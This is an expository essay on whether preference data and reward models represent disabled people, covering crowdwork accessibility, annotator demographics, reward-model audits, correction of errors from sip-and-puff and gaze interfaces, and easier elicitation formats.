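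Because of approval ratings, a bad spell can limit a worker's access to tasks even after it ends. A requester can reject finished work without paying for it, each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, and many requesters don't accept workers with low ratings. If a requester's cutoff is 95 percent, a worker with 100 approved tasks falls below it after six rejections and then needs 14 approvals in a row to get back. *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports that one worker with depression made mistakes during a bad spell, got rejections and stopped working on the site for a while. Another, who had depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, believed that requesters had rejected answers because the answers "were not mainstream". Rejecting answers for that reason would bias a survey of opinions or preferences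 toward common views.

### The disabled people who take part anyway

Many disabled people do crowdwork. Rechkemmer and Yin surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk in October 2020. Of the 1,097 workers who remained after unreliable responses were removed, 181 (16.5 percent) reported a disability. An earlier estimate was about 22 percent. Rechkemmer and Yin put the figure for all American adults at roughly 26 percent, but their respondents were 37 on average and disability becomes more common with age, so the shortfall may be small after accounting for age.

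The more useful question is which disabled people are there.

| Reported difficulty | Workers | Share of the 181 | Share of all 1,097 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, bad nerves or anxiety | 83 | 46% | 7.6% |
| Back or neck | 76 | 42% | 6.9% |
| Arms or hands | 58 | 32% | 5.3% |
| Learning | 51 | 28% | 4.6% |
| Hearing | 28 | 15% | 2.6% |
| Seeing, even with glasses | 25 | 14% | 2.3% |

Workers could tick several boxes, but the categories describe health problems, not how people use a computer. A typist with arthritic wrists and a woman who answers through a sip-and-puff tube would both tick "arms or hands". The 58 people in that row may include several who use a switch, a head array or a gaze interface, or none. One worker with a neuromuscular disease could use a mouse, but he told Rechkemmer and Yin that he couldn't click fast enough and was "usually twice as slow" as other people.

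A survey run on the platform also can't count anyone the platform keeps out. Rechkemmer and Yin designed their questionnaire to work with screen readers and asked at the end whether anyone had had problems with it. As far as they could tell, nobody had run into a design problem. But people who couldn't get past the CAPTCHA or couldn't finish the questionnaire never saw that last question, and a sample of 100,000 workers would miss them too.

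Zyskowski and colleagues got around this by surveying disabled adults whether or not they did crowdwork. About 12.4 percent of them, or 78 people, had tried it. That share means little without the same figure for people who aren't disabled, and finding out who is missing would require a separate figure for each impairment and input device. Of the disabled people surveyed who did crowdwork, 28.1 percent reported difficulty completing tasks in the previous three months.

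The 16.5 percent could also be too high, because a careless worker who clicks at random may well answer "yes" when asked about disability. Rechkemmer and Yin invited the 181 back for a longer survey, and three of the 34 who completed it appeared to be spammers.

Disabled workers' share of the pool probably overstates their influence as well. In the first survey, they reported more trouble finishing tasks on time than other workers did, a fairly large difference of 0.62 standard deviations. A larger share of them worked only one or two hours a day. They were also less likely to have recently done voting tasks, which seem to be the site's closest equivalent to pairwise comparison. If disabled workers each gave half as many answers as everyone else, 16.5 percent of the workers would supply 9 percent of the answers.

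### Building a tool people can use

Making pairwise comparison accessible to blind people doesn't look expensive. *AD4EDU* (2026) describes an annotation tool for blind and low-vision raters, who compared audio descriptions of university lectures. The tool is a single file that opens in a web browser and works offline. It presents two descriptions, and the rater chooses A, B or "equally good" and writes a one-line reason. Sound plays only when the rater asks for it, so it doesn't overlap with the screen reader's speech. Every action has a one-key shortcut, plus an Alt-key version because screen readers often intercept single keys. The page follows WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, a stricter standard than the one that 98 of the Mechanical Turk surveys failed.

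The same tool would exhaust someone who uses a single switch, because it requires a written reason for each of 400 items. At the average scanning speed of 1.7 words per minute, a ten-word reason takes about six minutes, so 400 of them would take about 39 hours. Dropping the written reason would remove nearly all of that typing. Developers therefore have to judge accessibility separately for each device, and those who test only with a screen reader will still lose people who type slowly.

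Requesters can also adjust pay for people who work more slowly. For their longer survey, Rechkemmer and Yin paid $5 for the first 20 minutes and $1.25 for every five minutes after that. Slow workers therefore earned about the same per hour as fast ones, and some took breaks to rest or stretch. Zyskowski and colleagues recommended flexible time limits, labels showing which abilities a task needs, and a way for workers to contest damage to their reputation when a disability forced them to abandon a task. None of these changes is technically difficult, but requesters would have to accept slower and less predictable delivery.

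### Who annotates for language models

Developers publish little about their annotators, and what they publish tends to leave out disability. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. It later published the results of a voluntary, anonymous survey of them. The survey, as reproduced by González Barman and colleagues, covers gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. The percentages are consistent with 18 or 19 respondents, about half the team.

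OpenAI instructed the contractors to flag content that denigrated a protected class, including people with physical or mental disabilities. But readers can't tell from the published survey whether any of the contractors were disabled themselves.

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, includes much more information about who answered than the older InstructGPT paper does. More than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models, rated the replies and filled in a survey about themselves. The survey covered nine demographic attributes (age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location), but not disability.

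Even people who argue for diversity tend to forget disability. González Barman and colleagues name age, gender, religion, education and nationality as "obvious" criteria for choosing a diverse panel to write annotators' instructions, but leave out disability. They do say that developers should extend the list over time. They also suggest slightly overrepresenting marginalised groups among annotators to see how much the model's replies change, and disabled people would be a good group to try this with.

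Asking annotators about disability can put their privacy at risk and expose them to discrimination. Of the 19 disabled workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's longer survey who talked to other workers, 11 had never mentioned their condition, and six of those were worried about privacy or discrimination. An anonymous survey like OpenAI's avoids most of the risk, but an audit needs to connect the answers to the preference data, and anonymity prevents that.

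ChatGPT's users also give feedback, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and occasional choices between two replies. They are far more varied than 40 contractors, but González Barman and colleagues warn that the people who click may differ from those who don't. A thumbs-up takes a single press, which should suit a switch user. However, if the button has no label in the page's code, a screen reader will announce a button but not its purpose, as it did with the form fields on Mechanical Turk.

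### Audits of reward models

Reward models probably predict a group's preferences less accurately when those preferences are missing from the training data. Two audits from 2025 tested this for many groups, but neither could test it for disabled people.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys, each paired with every possible answer. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and measured how closely they matched the real answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a similar test using PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and matches varied more between models than between groups. But the groups that matched best were largely the same across models. On the American questions, the average correlation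 between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The seven reward models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models simply copy their annotators, since 89 percent of the contractors in OpenAI's survey had a degree. It isn't a contradiction, because the seven models learned from data provided by other people, but it suggests that changing who annotates may not move a model toward the new annotators' views.

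Disability came up only in Elle's test for stereotypes. In this test, a model reads a short story about two people and a question about them, then scores three answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one saying there isn't enough information. The models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. That is a fault in what the models assume about disabled people, but a model could pass this test and still be bad at predicting which replies disabled people prefer.

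Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured preferences more directly in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They converted PRISM participants' ratings into pairwise comparisons and counted how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the reply the participant preferred. For each attribute, they then took the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement with a model.

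| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 |

When there are many small groups, the gap between the best and worst tends to be large by chance alone, and religion divides people into many groups. For one model, a 10.1-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant. Most of the gaps for ethnicity and location are much harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues also found that two models with the same underlying language model but different preference data had different gaps, 14.9 versus 9.9 points for religion and 8.1 versus 5.1 for location. This is probably the best sign in either audit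 that the preference data matter, though neither tested whether recruiting different annotators would narrow a gap.

An auditor repeating this audit for disability would need to know how often each person's recorded answers differ from the ones they meant to give, as well as who is disabled, before concluding whose preferences the model had missed. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70 percent of the choices people mean to make, in every group. If one group's devices flip a fifth of their answers, the measured agreement for that group will be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. The audit would show an 8-point gap, about as large as the worst one for ethnicity, even though the model represents every group equally well. The gap for English proficiency may already include some of this error, because people who read English less easily may rate replies less consistently.

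### What happens inside an AI company

Recruiting disabled people doesn't help if someone later throws their data away. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI practitioners at one large software company. One data scientist had found unintelligible recordings in a speech dataset. A coworker thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this, and nobody had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out of the analysis.

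Another data scientist said that people with speech disabilities probably couldn't use a voice product that required an active conversation, and would therefore "definitely not be able to surface feedback" about it. A company that relies on complaints won't hear from the users its product serves worst.

Testing before release had a similar gap. A safety analyst said the team looked at gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Teams that did want disabled participants often struggled to find the right ones. One manager's team aimed for 10 percent of participants to have a disability of any kind, or two people in a study of 20. The company's standard screening form had only three questions, too few to identify people with, for example, a missing limb. In another case, approval to study users of assistive technology took so long that the team had moved on by the time it came.

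These accounts come from one company and mostly concern product development, so they don't show how paid annotation works. The practitioners also volunteered for the interviews, at least one of them to argue that the company should do better. But the company had informal ways of hearing from disabled people. A group of disabled employees collected feedback on products, and volunteers tested models from the perspective of different groups, including disabled people. Moharana and colleagues report that this work was often outside people's official jobs, so it presumably depends on their having spare time.

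### How many people it would take

In theory, recruiting more disabled people can make up for short or noisy feedback records. In the robot example, someone with 41 answers and a 20 percent flip rate had about a sixth of the usual influence, so a developer would need about six such people to match one person with a full, clean record. Recruiting disabled people only in proportion to their share of the population would not close that gap.

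Equal influence per person does little for users with rare impairments. If one user in a hundred relies on a switch or a breath tube, a representative pool of 1,000 annotators contains ten of them. Even if none of their answers were flipped and they gave as many as everyone else, they would supply only 1 percent of the data, and a single shared score would follow the other 99 percent wherever the two groups disagreed.

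But ten people could be enough to reveal the disagreement. If each gave 41 answers about the two approach speeds, and all had group B's preference and a 20 percent flip rate, about 31 percent of their 410 recorded answers would favour the fast approach. Random error would typically move that figure by only two or three points. A developer who had recorded which answers came from these ten people could see that they preferred the slow approach, even though the pooled model chose the fast one.

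## The case for correcting the signal from assistive devices

If ten people mean to choose the fast approach 18 percent of the time and their devices flip a fifth of their answers, the data will show about 31 percent. Recruiting those people adds the distorted rate to the dataset, but engineers who build assistive devices would rather recover the intended one. In their view, a woman who answers through a breath tube has preferences as definite as anyone's, and the error arises between her mouth and the computer. She doesn't need to try harder, because a learning algorithm can infer what she meant from her answers and her device's usual errors.

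Most of the research behind this view is about typing and steering robots, where the user gives commands. Learning a person's preferences is a different task, and only some of the results apply to it.

### From an intended action to a recorded breath

Most robot software treats whatever signal it receives as the user's command. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) instead modelled how a user produces a sip-and-puff command.

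The user decides what the robot should do, such as move its arm forward. She then chooses the breath she believes will produce this action, say a soft puff. The device records a breath, which may not be the one she intended, and the software receives only that recording. Her "internal model" of the controls is the probability that she chooses a particular breath for a particular action, which allows for people forgetting which breath does what. The input distortion model is the probability that the device records one breath when she intended another.

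Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then works backwards from the recording to the action:

P(action | recorded breath) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(recorded breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)

The sum runs over the four breaths she might have intended. P(action) is how likely each action was before she breathed, given the software's information about the task.

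In an invented example, the arm is halfway to a cup and already in the right mode, so the software gives "move forward" a probability of 90 percent and "switch mode" 10 percent. The device records a hard puff, the command to switch. This user's soft puffs register as hard ones 20 percent of the time, her hard puffs register correctly 90 percent of the time, and she picks the right puff for an action 95 percent of the time. If she wanted to move forward, the chance of a recorded hard puff was 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.235. If she wanted to switch, it was 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.865. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.212 for moving and 0.087 for switching, so there is a 71 percent chance she meant to move forward.

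This result depended mostly on the starting probabilities. If each action had started at 50 percent, the software would have calculated a 79 percent probability that she wanted to switch, given the same hard puff.

The software then has to decide whether to act on its guess. Gopinath and colleagues had it step in only when the inferred command differed from the recorded one and the remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy, was below a set threshold. Otherwise, the recorded command went through unchanged. When the software did step in, one version blocked the recorded command and another replaced it with the inferred one.

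### Measuring one person's errors

To estimate the input distortion model, Gopinath and colleagues trained each person on the device and then showed prompts such as "Soft Puff" on a screen. The person had five seconds to produce that breath and got no feedback. The results give a small table for each person, showing how often each intended breath registered as a soft puff, a hard puff, a soft sip or a hard sip. In a separate test, the researchers measured how well people remembered the controls by showing them a picture of a robot action and asking for the matching breath.

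For a two-answer comparison, the prompts could be as simple as "choose left", but twenty of them wouldn't be enough. If the true flip rate is 20 percent, there is about a one in five chance that six or more of the twenty will be flipped, giving an estimate of 30 percent or higher. A hundred prompts would typically give an estimate within about four points of the truth. At five seconds each, they would take a little over eight minutes, about as long as eleven of the video comparisons in the kitchen study. That's a real burden for someone who can manage 41 comparisons, but it seems worth doing once if the error rate doesn't change.

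### Tests with a breath tube

Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along set paths. The robot could move in two directions and rotate, but only one of these at a time. Each person made 12 attempts with no help, 12 with blocking and 12 with correction, each lasting up to 50 seconds.

Correction worked best. People finished sooner, reached the goal more often and reported a significantly lower workload. Each route needed five mode switches, and people without help used up to three times as many even when they succeeded. Both kinds of help reduced this to five, but attempts with blocking took the longest. With three modes, two switches in the wrong direction lead to the same mode as one in the correct direction, so people without help could recover from a mistake by repeating it, while the blocking system stopped people until they chose the correct direction.

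These conditions were close to ideal, since the software knew the route and therefore which switch was best at each moment. Gopinath and colleagues also don't report that any of the ten participants had a disability. In their simulations, both kinds of help became less useful as the user's memory of the controls got worse, so correction may help least while someone is still learning.

In the cup-fetching study, which used a real arm and involved two people with spinal cord injuries, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues no longer assumed a known route. They assumed instead that nobody intends a collision, so their software stepped in only when a command would have made the arm hit something. It then estimated what the user had meant, and blocked the command if the estimate was too uncertain. With this help neither person hit anything, though both had without it. The man's attempts took about 30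 percent less time, but he still completed only one of the two. Both people switched modes more overall, and participants felt that the robot was getting in their way.

The calibration also caused trouble because its test of whether the woman knew the controls confused her, which made her personal model noisy. An engineer who trusted that model would have expected her to make the same mistakes in real use, even though the test had caused them. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend calibrating people on tasks that closely resemble real use.

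Tests with healthy people can mislead in a more basic way. In *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface*, Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours (2020) let users pick a robot arm's mode with a short sequence of sips and puffs instead of waiting for a scrolling menu to reach it. Eight healthy people aged 23 to 33 finished three tasks 30 to 42 percent faster with the sequences, and all eight preferred them. But if a device misreads one breath in five, it reads a sequence of three breaths correctly only 51 percent of the time, so the same design could easily slow down someone with poor breath control. Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours say tests with actual users of assistive robots should come next.

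### Whether the person or the interface is at fault

In 2019, Nejati Javaremi, Young and Argall published a study of how people operate the interfaces of assistive devices. According to Gopinath and colleagues' summary, the type of interface significantly affected the timing, noise and accuracy of people's signals. Software that shared control with the user performed worse when it ignored these differences.

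Gopinath and colleagues then ran a pilot test in which they limited a joystick and a head array to the few commands that a sip-and-puff device offers. Performance with both got worse and became similar to performance with the sip-and-puff device. Much of the apparent clumsiness with a sip-and-puff device therefore comes from having so few commands, which supports the engineers' view, since the same limit would make anyone look clumsier.

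Gaze interfaces make errors that depend on screen position. The eleven people with motor impairments whom Loke and colleagues tested differed greatly in where their gaze settled when they tried to cover the whole screen. One would have done best with controls at the upper left, another with controls near the bottom. If an annotation page always put "prefer the right video" where a user had trouble looking, that user's recorded choices would show a preference for whichever video was on the left. Randomly swapping which side each video appears on turns this bias into ordinary noise, which is much easier to correct.

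Loke and colleagues also tried showing people a dot where the tracker thought they were looking. Overall, people hit more targets with the dot but took longer, and some chased it around the screen. With only eleven people, neither difference was statistically significant.

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typing interface that keeps learning from its user's corrections during normal use. A webcam films the user's eyes while they look at one of eight words on a screen, and the interface types its best guess at the word they chose. If the guess is wrong, the user presses backspace. A model learns to predict, from the eye image and the typed word, whether the user will delete that word. For each word, the interface multiplies the predicted chance that the user will keep it by the ordinary gaze tracker's estimate, then types the word with the highest result. Gao and colleagues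 call this a reward model, but it scores whether the interface typed the word the user intended, not what the user likes.

Twelve people with an average age of 21, none with a reported disability, tried X2T. The ordinary tracker got worse over 250 selections, probably because people moved their heads and the light changed. X2T held steady and was more accurate for ten of the twelve. In another test, one person with a brain implant chose among four buttons. X2T picked the right one 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for an interface trained on older recordings.

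The method needs a reliable way for users to signal mistakes. The twelve participants deleted mistakes and left correct words alone in 98.6 percent of cases, and in the implant test the software pressed backspace automatically. A breath tube that garbles someone's answers will garble their corrections too. The method may still tolerate many such errors. When Gao and colleagues replayed the gaze data and deliberately flipped some of the feedback, X2T beat the ordinary tracker over a wide range of error rates and did worse only when the feedback was completely random.

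An undo command would work well for preference questions. If the screen showed "You chose the slow approach", a woman using a sip-and-puff device could immediately reject a misread puff, and the software would learn something about how she breathes from each rejection.

### Mistaking a limit for a wish

Even when a device records every movement correctly, the learner can still draw the wrong conclusion because it misjudges what else the person could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The user wants the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

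Suppose this person spills three quarters of the coffee, and the robot is inferring whether they want to keep it or spill it. The robot assumes they could have spilled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. With β at 5 and reward running from 0 to 1 with the amount kept or spilled, the demonstration is about twelve times more likely if they want to spill the coffee than if they want to keep it. If the robot instead knows that they could only spill three quarters or all of it, the same demonstration is about three and a half times more likely if they want to keep it.

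A robot will never know exactly which options a user has, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it should overestimate or underestimate them. They analysed a simplified case in which the user always picks the best available option. A robot that overestimates the options may become certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that underestimates them may learn nothing, because a choice it takes to be the user's only option fits every goal equally well. Learning nothing is the better failure because the robot remains uncertain and can still detect that it needs to ask.

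Waiting for users to reveal their limits would take too long, because people who are trying to teach don't show their worst attempts. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a user can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and even after 50 demonstrations the chance that the robot has seen the cup turned over is at most 29 percent. They instead had the robot generate alternatives: the user's own demonstration with small random slips, with fewer joystick commands, or with commands held steady for longer. The robot then compares the real demonstration with these easier versions to find what the real one does better.

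The researchers tested this with ten university students (average age 22). Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks using controls that the researchers had limited or made unreliable. For example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The new method estimated participants' goals more accurately than a standard method that assumed participants could do anything, and participants strongly preferred its results. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the limits and applied them to everyone. The experiment didn't include a tremor that comes and goes.

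*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies mistakes about the choice set and finds that some kinds do no harm on average. So engineers don't need to describe every user's abilities perfectly, but they do need to avoid greatly overestimating them.

In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to keep the user's limits out of what the robot learns. They recorded demonstrations of picking up an object with a joystick that moved a robot arm along one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds. Their method took 12 because the robot learned how close each position was to the goal, ignored which movements the person had used to get there, and could then look for its own route. It estimated values for positions that no demonstration had reached by interpolating between points where its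 estimates were reliable.

In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. A robot that copied the demonstrations reached the goal 12 percent of the time. A robot trained with the new method reached it every time, and all of its actions were outside the demonstrator's limits.

Anyone would want a robot fetching a cup to correct for the joystick's limits, but the same correction could be wrong when the robot is approaching someone in a wheelchair. If she steers it towards herself slowly because she likes it slow, a method that attributes her speed to the joystick will speed the robot up against her wishes. Li and colleagues restrict their method to tasks with a clear goal state, which doesn't cover preferences about how the robot gets there. None of their experiments involved disabled users, so they don't show whether those users would like the result.

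### What carries over to comparisons

Choice set errors are a much smaller problem for pairwise comparisons than for demonstrations, since the system lists the two options, but they can still occur. If a hard sip means "right" and a user can't reliably produce one, her real choice set is closer to one option than two. If the question times out and the software records whichever video it highlighted first, it will register a preference for that video when she was only slow to answer. If she has no strong view and the page has no button for saying so, the data will still show her preferring one of the videos.

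The input distortion model carries over almost directly, because a breath that selects a video is physically the same as one that moves an arm. The full Bayesian correction does not, because it also depends on predicting what she wants. An arm halfway to a cup is good evidence that she wants to keep moving it, but watching two videos doesn't indicate which one she prefers, and that preference is what the software is meant to learn. The software can therefore estimate how many of her 41 answers the device flipped, but not which ones.

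The engineer can also try to reduce errors before they enter the data. If the device flips a fifth of answers at random, the software could require two puffs for each answer and accept the answer only when they match. The error rate would drop from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The two puffs would disagree about a third of the time and have to be repeated, so an answer would take about three puffs on average, but the woman would watch each pair of videos only once. This works less well if the errors come in runs, for example when there is saliva in the tube.

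### Correcting the 31 percent

Let p be the share of answers in which a user means to choose the fast approach, f the rate at which her device flips answers, and o the share recorded as fast. Then

o = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (o − f) / (1 − 2f)

With 30.9 percent recorded and a flip rate of 20 percent, p is (0.309 − 0.2)/0.6, or 18 percent, which is what group B intended. Pooling the corrected figure with an equal number of answers from group A makes the slow approach win, as it did before any flips.

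The result depends heavily on the flip rate that the engineer assumes.

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred share for fast | Inferred score, fast minus slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | −0.80 |
| 10% | 26% | −1.04 |
| 20% (correct) | 18% | −1.50 |
| 30% | 2% | −3.77 |
| 35% | −14% | Impossible |

Assuming a 10 percent error rate makes her preference look about a third weaker than it is. Assuming 30 percent makes it look two and a half times as strong, as if she were terrified of the fast approach. Ghosal and colleagues found it safer to underestimate people's reliability than to overestimate it, but here overestimating is safer, because subtracting errors that never happened creates a preference nobody expressed. A calibration with twenty prompts could easily produce the 30 percent figure by chance.

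An exaggerated preference hardly matters for a robot with one user and two options, because the slow approach wins in every row that gives a possible answer. It starts to matter when the robot weighs speed against something else, such as how long dinner takes to arrive. In a shared model, it also affects other people by giving group B more influence than it should have.

Small samples make the estimate even less reliable. With 41 answers, random variation would typically move the estimate by about 6 points if no answers were flipped, and by about 12 points if the flip rate were known to be 20 percent.

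In practice, an engineer can build the flips into the training objective instead of subtracting them afterwards. The model's probability for a recorded "fast" becomes

P(recorded fast) = (1 − f) × P(fast) + f × P(slow)

where the probabilities on the right come from the Bradley–Terry formula. A learner that knows the device makes mistakes no longer treats every surprising answer as strong evidence against its current scores. An engineer can also add a mild assumption that extreme preferences are rare, which would keep the 30 percent row from getting so far out of hand.

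This method works in a pooled dataset only if every answer has a label that links it to a flip rate. As Chhan and colleagues point out, public preference datasets typically don't record who gave each answer. The method therefore suits an assistive robot, whose user and device are known, much better than it suits today's language model training.

### Noise or indifference

The formula for o has two unknowns, and the comparison data supply only one number. A record of 31 percent could come from a fairly strong preference and a device that flips a fifth of the answers, or from a mild preference and a perfect device. A record near 50 percent could mean that the woman doesn't care how the robot approaches or that her device is close to useless.

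Asking about a wider range of robot behaviors helps somewhat to distinguish device errors from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two approach speeds will still give a firm answer about a robot that rams her wheelchair. If her device flips a fifth of her answers, it will record the wrong answer to even the easiest questions about a fifth of the time. So an engineer could include a few pairs with an obvious answer and estimate the flip rate from those.

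An engineer can misjudge which answers are obvious. A sighted engineer might be sure that nobody wants a robot that beeps constantly as it moves, while a blind user might want the beeping so they know where the robot is. The engineer would then count the user's real preference as a device error and wrongly adjust the rest of their answers to compensate. This becomes more likely the more a person's needs differ from the engineer's. Prompts such as "choose left" avoid the problem because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

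### When the error rate changes

Calibration measures a person's errors at one moment. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) report in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* that the help a person needs can change during the day with pain or fatigue, and over longer periods with rehabilitation, illness or ageing. Gopinath and colleagues note that fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw all cause breath errors, but they left modelling fatigue to later work.

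Suppose a user's flip rate rises steadily from 10 percent at the start of a session to 30 percent at the end, averaging 20 percent. An engineer who calibrates the device at the start, when the user is fresh, will assume a rate of 10 percent and infer that she chooses fast 26 percent of the time. An engineer who calibrates it at the end, when she is exhausted, will assume 30 percent and infer that she chooses fast 2 percent of the time. Both engineers measured the flip rate correctly at the time of calibration. Spreading the calibration prompts through the session, say one after every few comparisons, would bring the estimated flip rate close to the 20 percent average.

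It is less clear how fast error rates change. *Evaluation of head orientation and neck muscle EMG signals* reports no significant difference between the second and third blocks of a three-block session in which people controlled a robot arm with their head, their face and neck muscles, or a joystick. But one session can't show what happens late in the day or in a bad week. Gao and colleagues' test with a brain implant gives some idea of longer-term change. An interface trained on recordings at least two weeks old never picked the top button, even when the user wanted it.

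### When correction overrides the user

Gopinath and colleagues consider it a benefit that their system fixes mistakes "without the user's awareness", because this saves effort. But a user who doesn't notice a correction can't object when it's wrong. Participants in the follow-up study did notice the robot resisting them, and they were confused partly because they didn't understand what the system was doing.

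Some people would rather do the work themselves. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, two volunteers tried head and voice control of a wheelchair. They had trouble with the voice commands but were satisfied to be in charge and to finish tasks without the system's help. Argall (2016) argues that the user's acceptance, rather than a performance score, should determine how much control an assistive device takes.

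One way to respect this is to let people adjust how much a device helps them while they use it, as Jain and Argall (2016) proposed. *AdaptaFace* (2026) describes a webcam system that corrects facial gestures. People with conditions including spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy and cerebral palsy tested it, and they could set the strength of the help from 1 to 20, with 5 as the default. Higher settings steer the gesture harder towards the command, but setting the strength too high makes it overshoot.

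Overriding is harder to notice in preference learning because nothing moves. Suppose an engineer applies the full Bayesian method to the woman's comparisons and takes the starting probabilities from earlier users, 90 percent of whom liked the fast approach. Her device flips a fifth of her answers, and it records "slow" for this one. The probability that she meant "fast" is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69 percent. The follow-up study by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 0.9, which for a choice between two options lets the software act at about 68 percent confidence. With that threshold, the software would change this and every other "slow" she gave to "fast", and her record would show her always agreeing with the majority.

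An engineer can avoid this by correcting only for what calibration shows about the device, and by giving other people's preferences little or no weight in the starting probabilities. It also helps to keep the original answers and to show the woman the conclusion in plain words, such as "The robot will approach slowly", with an easy way to reject it.

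## The case for asking easier questions

Correcting a breath tube's errors doesn't reduce the number of videos its user has to watch. If an engineer asks her for 153 comparisons, she may well become too tired to finish, even with a perfect device. Some researchers therefore think the problem is the question, and that people with severe paralysis can say what they want from a robot in a few minutes if asked in the right way.

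### Three formats, ten people

Shankar and colleagues tested this with ten adults who had paralysis from conditions such as ALS, spinal cord injury or stroke. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 on the physical part and close to full marks on the cognitive part. They watched recordings of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them over. The aim was to learn how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. Everyone used all three formats, in an order that varied between people.

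| Format | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for the settings in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two configurations, for every possible pair | Stopped at 30 min, with about 41 of 153 done |
| Free language | Watched the whole task in phases and commented by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |

The comments ran from 4 words to 226, with an average of 73.

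Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on all six NASA-TLX ratings. Compared with the questionnaire, it scored better on mental demand, physical demand and people's sense of their own performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who came to the task exhausted from the comparisons. Without that person, free language did better on those ratings too. But dropping one of ten participants after seeing the results isn't very convincing. They also call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test for it.

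### From a remark to a rule

"That scared me, it's too fast!" is useful feedback, but a robot can't execute it. In pilot tests, a language model that turned remarks directly into rules made severe logical errors. Shankar and colleagues therefore added an intermediate step taken from occupational therapy.

The language model receives the remark, a description of each phase of the task, and the user's background, including their diagnosis, mobility aids and input devices. It sorts this information into categories therapists use, such as the person's muscle weakness, values, habits and the room they are in. Then it writes down what the person seems to want, with a default, any exceptions and a reason. In one example, the robot stays at a medium distance by default but keeps farther away when it approaches from the side, because the user disliked having it in their personal space.

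The model next turns these statements into one decision tree per setting. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what the robot is doing, and each path through it ends in a setting such as "slow". The program repeats the process ten times, and a language model from another company scores the ten results, checking that each question tests one thing and that every path ends in a permitted setting. If none of the ten is flawless, a person reviews them. The scoring covers only the form of the trees, so a perfectly formed tree could still make the robot approach too fast.

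Two experts looked for all 42 written statements in the trees and found every one. Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning and the final rules, and Shankar and colleagues report that the therapists found the rules safe and faithful to what the users had said. The paper's figures of 93 and 90 percent measure how often all three therapists' ratings fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so three ratings of 2 would count as agreement. The ten participants also reviewed the rules made from their own remarks, and most were willing to use a robot that followed them.

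### How strong the comparison is

The questionnaire was the fastest format by two minutes. Shankar and colleagues object that somebody has to write a new one for every new robot skill. But their own method needs a list of settings and a description of each phase of the task, which is most of what a questionnaire contains.

Pairwise comparison did badly partly because the study used its most laborious form, which asks about every pair of options. Eighteen options make 153 pairs. If that's where the number came from, finding a person's favourite would take only 17 comparisons, with each winner facing the next option, or about twelve and a half minutes at the study's pace. Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair because preferences don't always line up in one order. Their example is a person who likes fast robots and silent robots but dislikes a fast, silent one, which might startle them.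 But a single ranking of whole behaviours can represent that preference by putting the fast, silent robot at the bottom.

They also argue that a system that chooses its questions as it goes would still ask too many, but they didn't test one. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, such systems made most of their progress in the first ten questions. Ten comparisons at 44 seconds each take 7 minutes 20 seconds, about a minute longer than free language took. Real users may need more questions than simulated ones, but such a system would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

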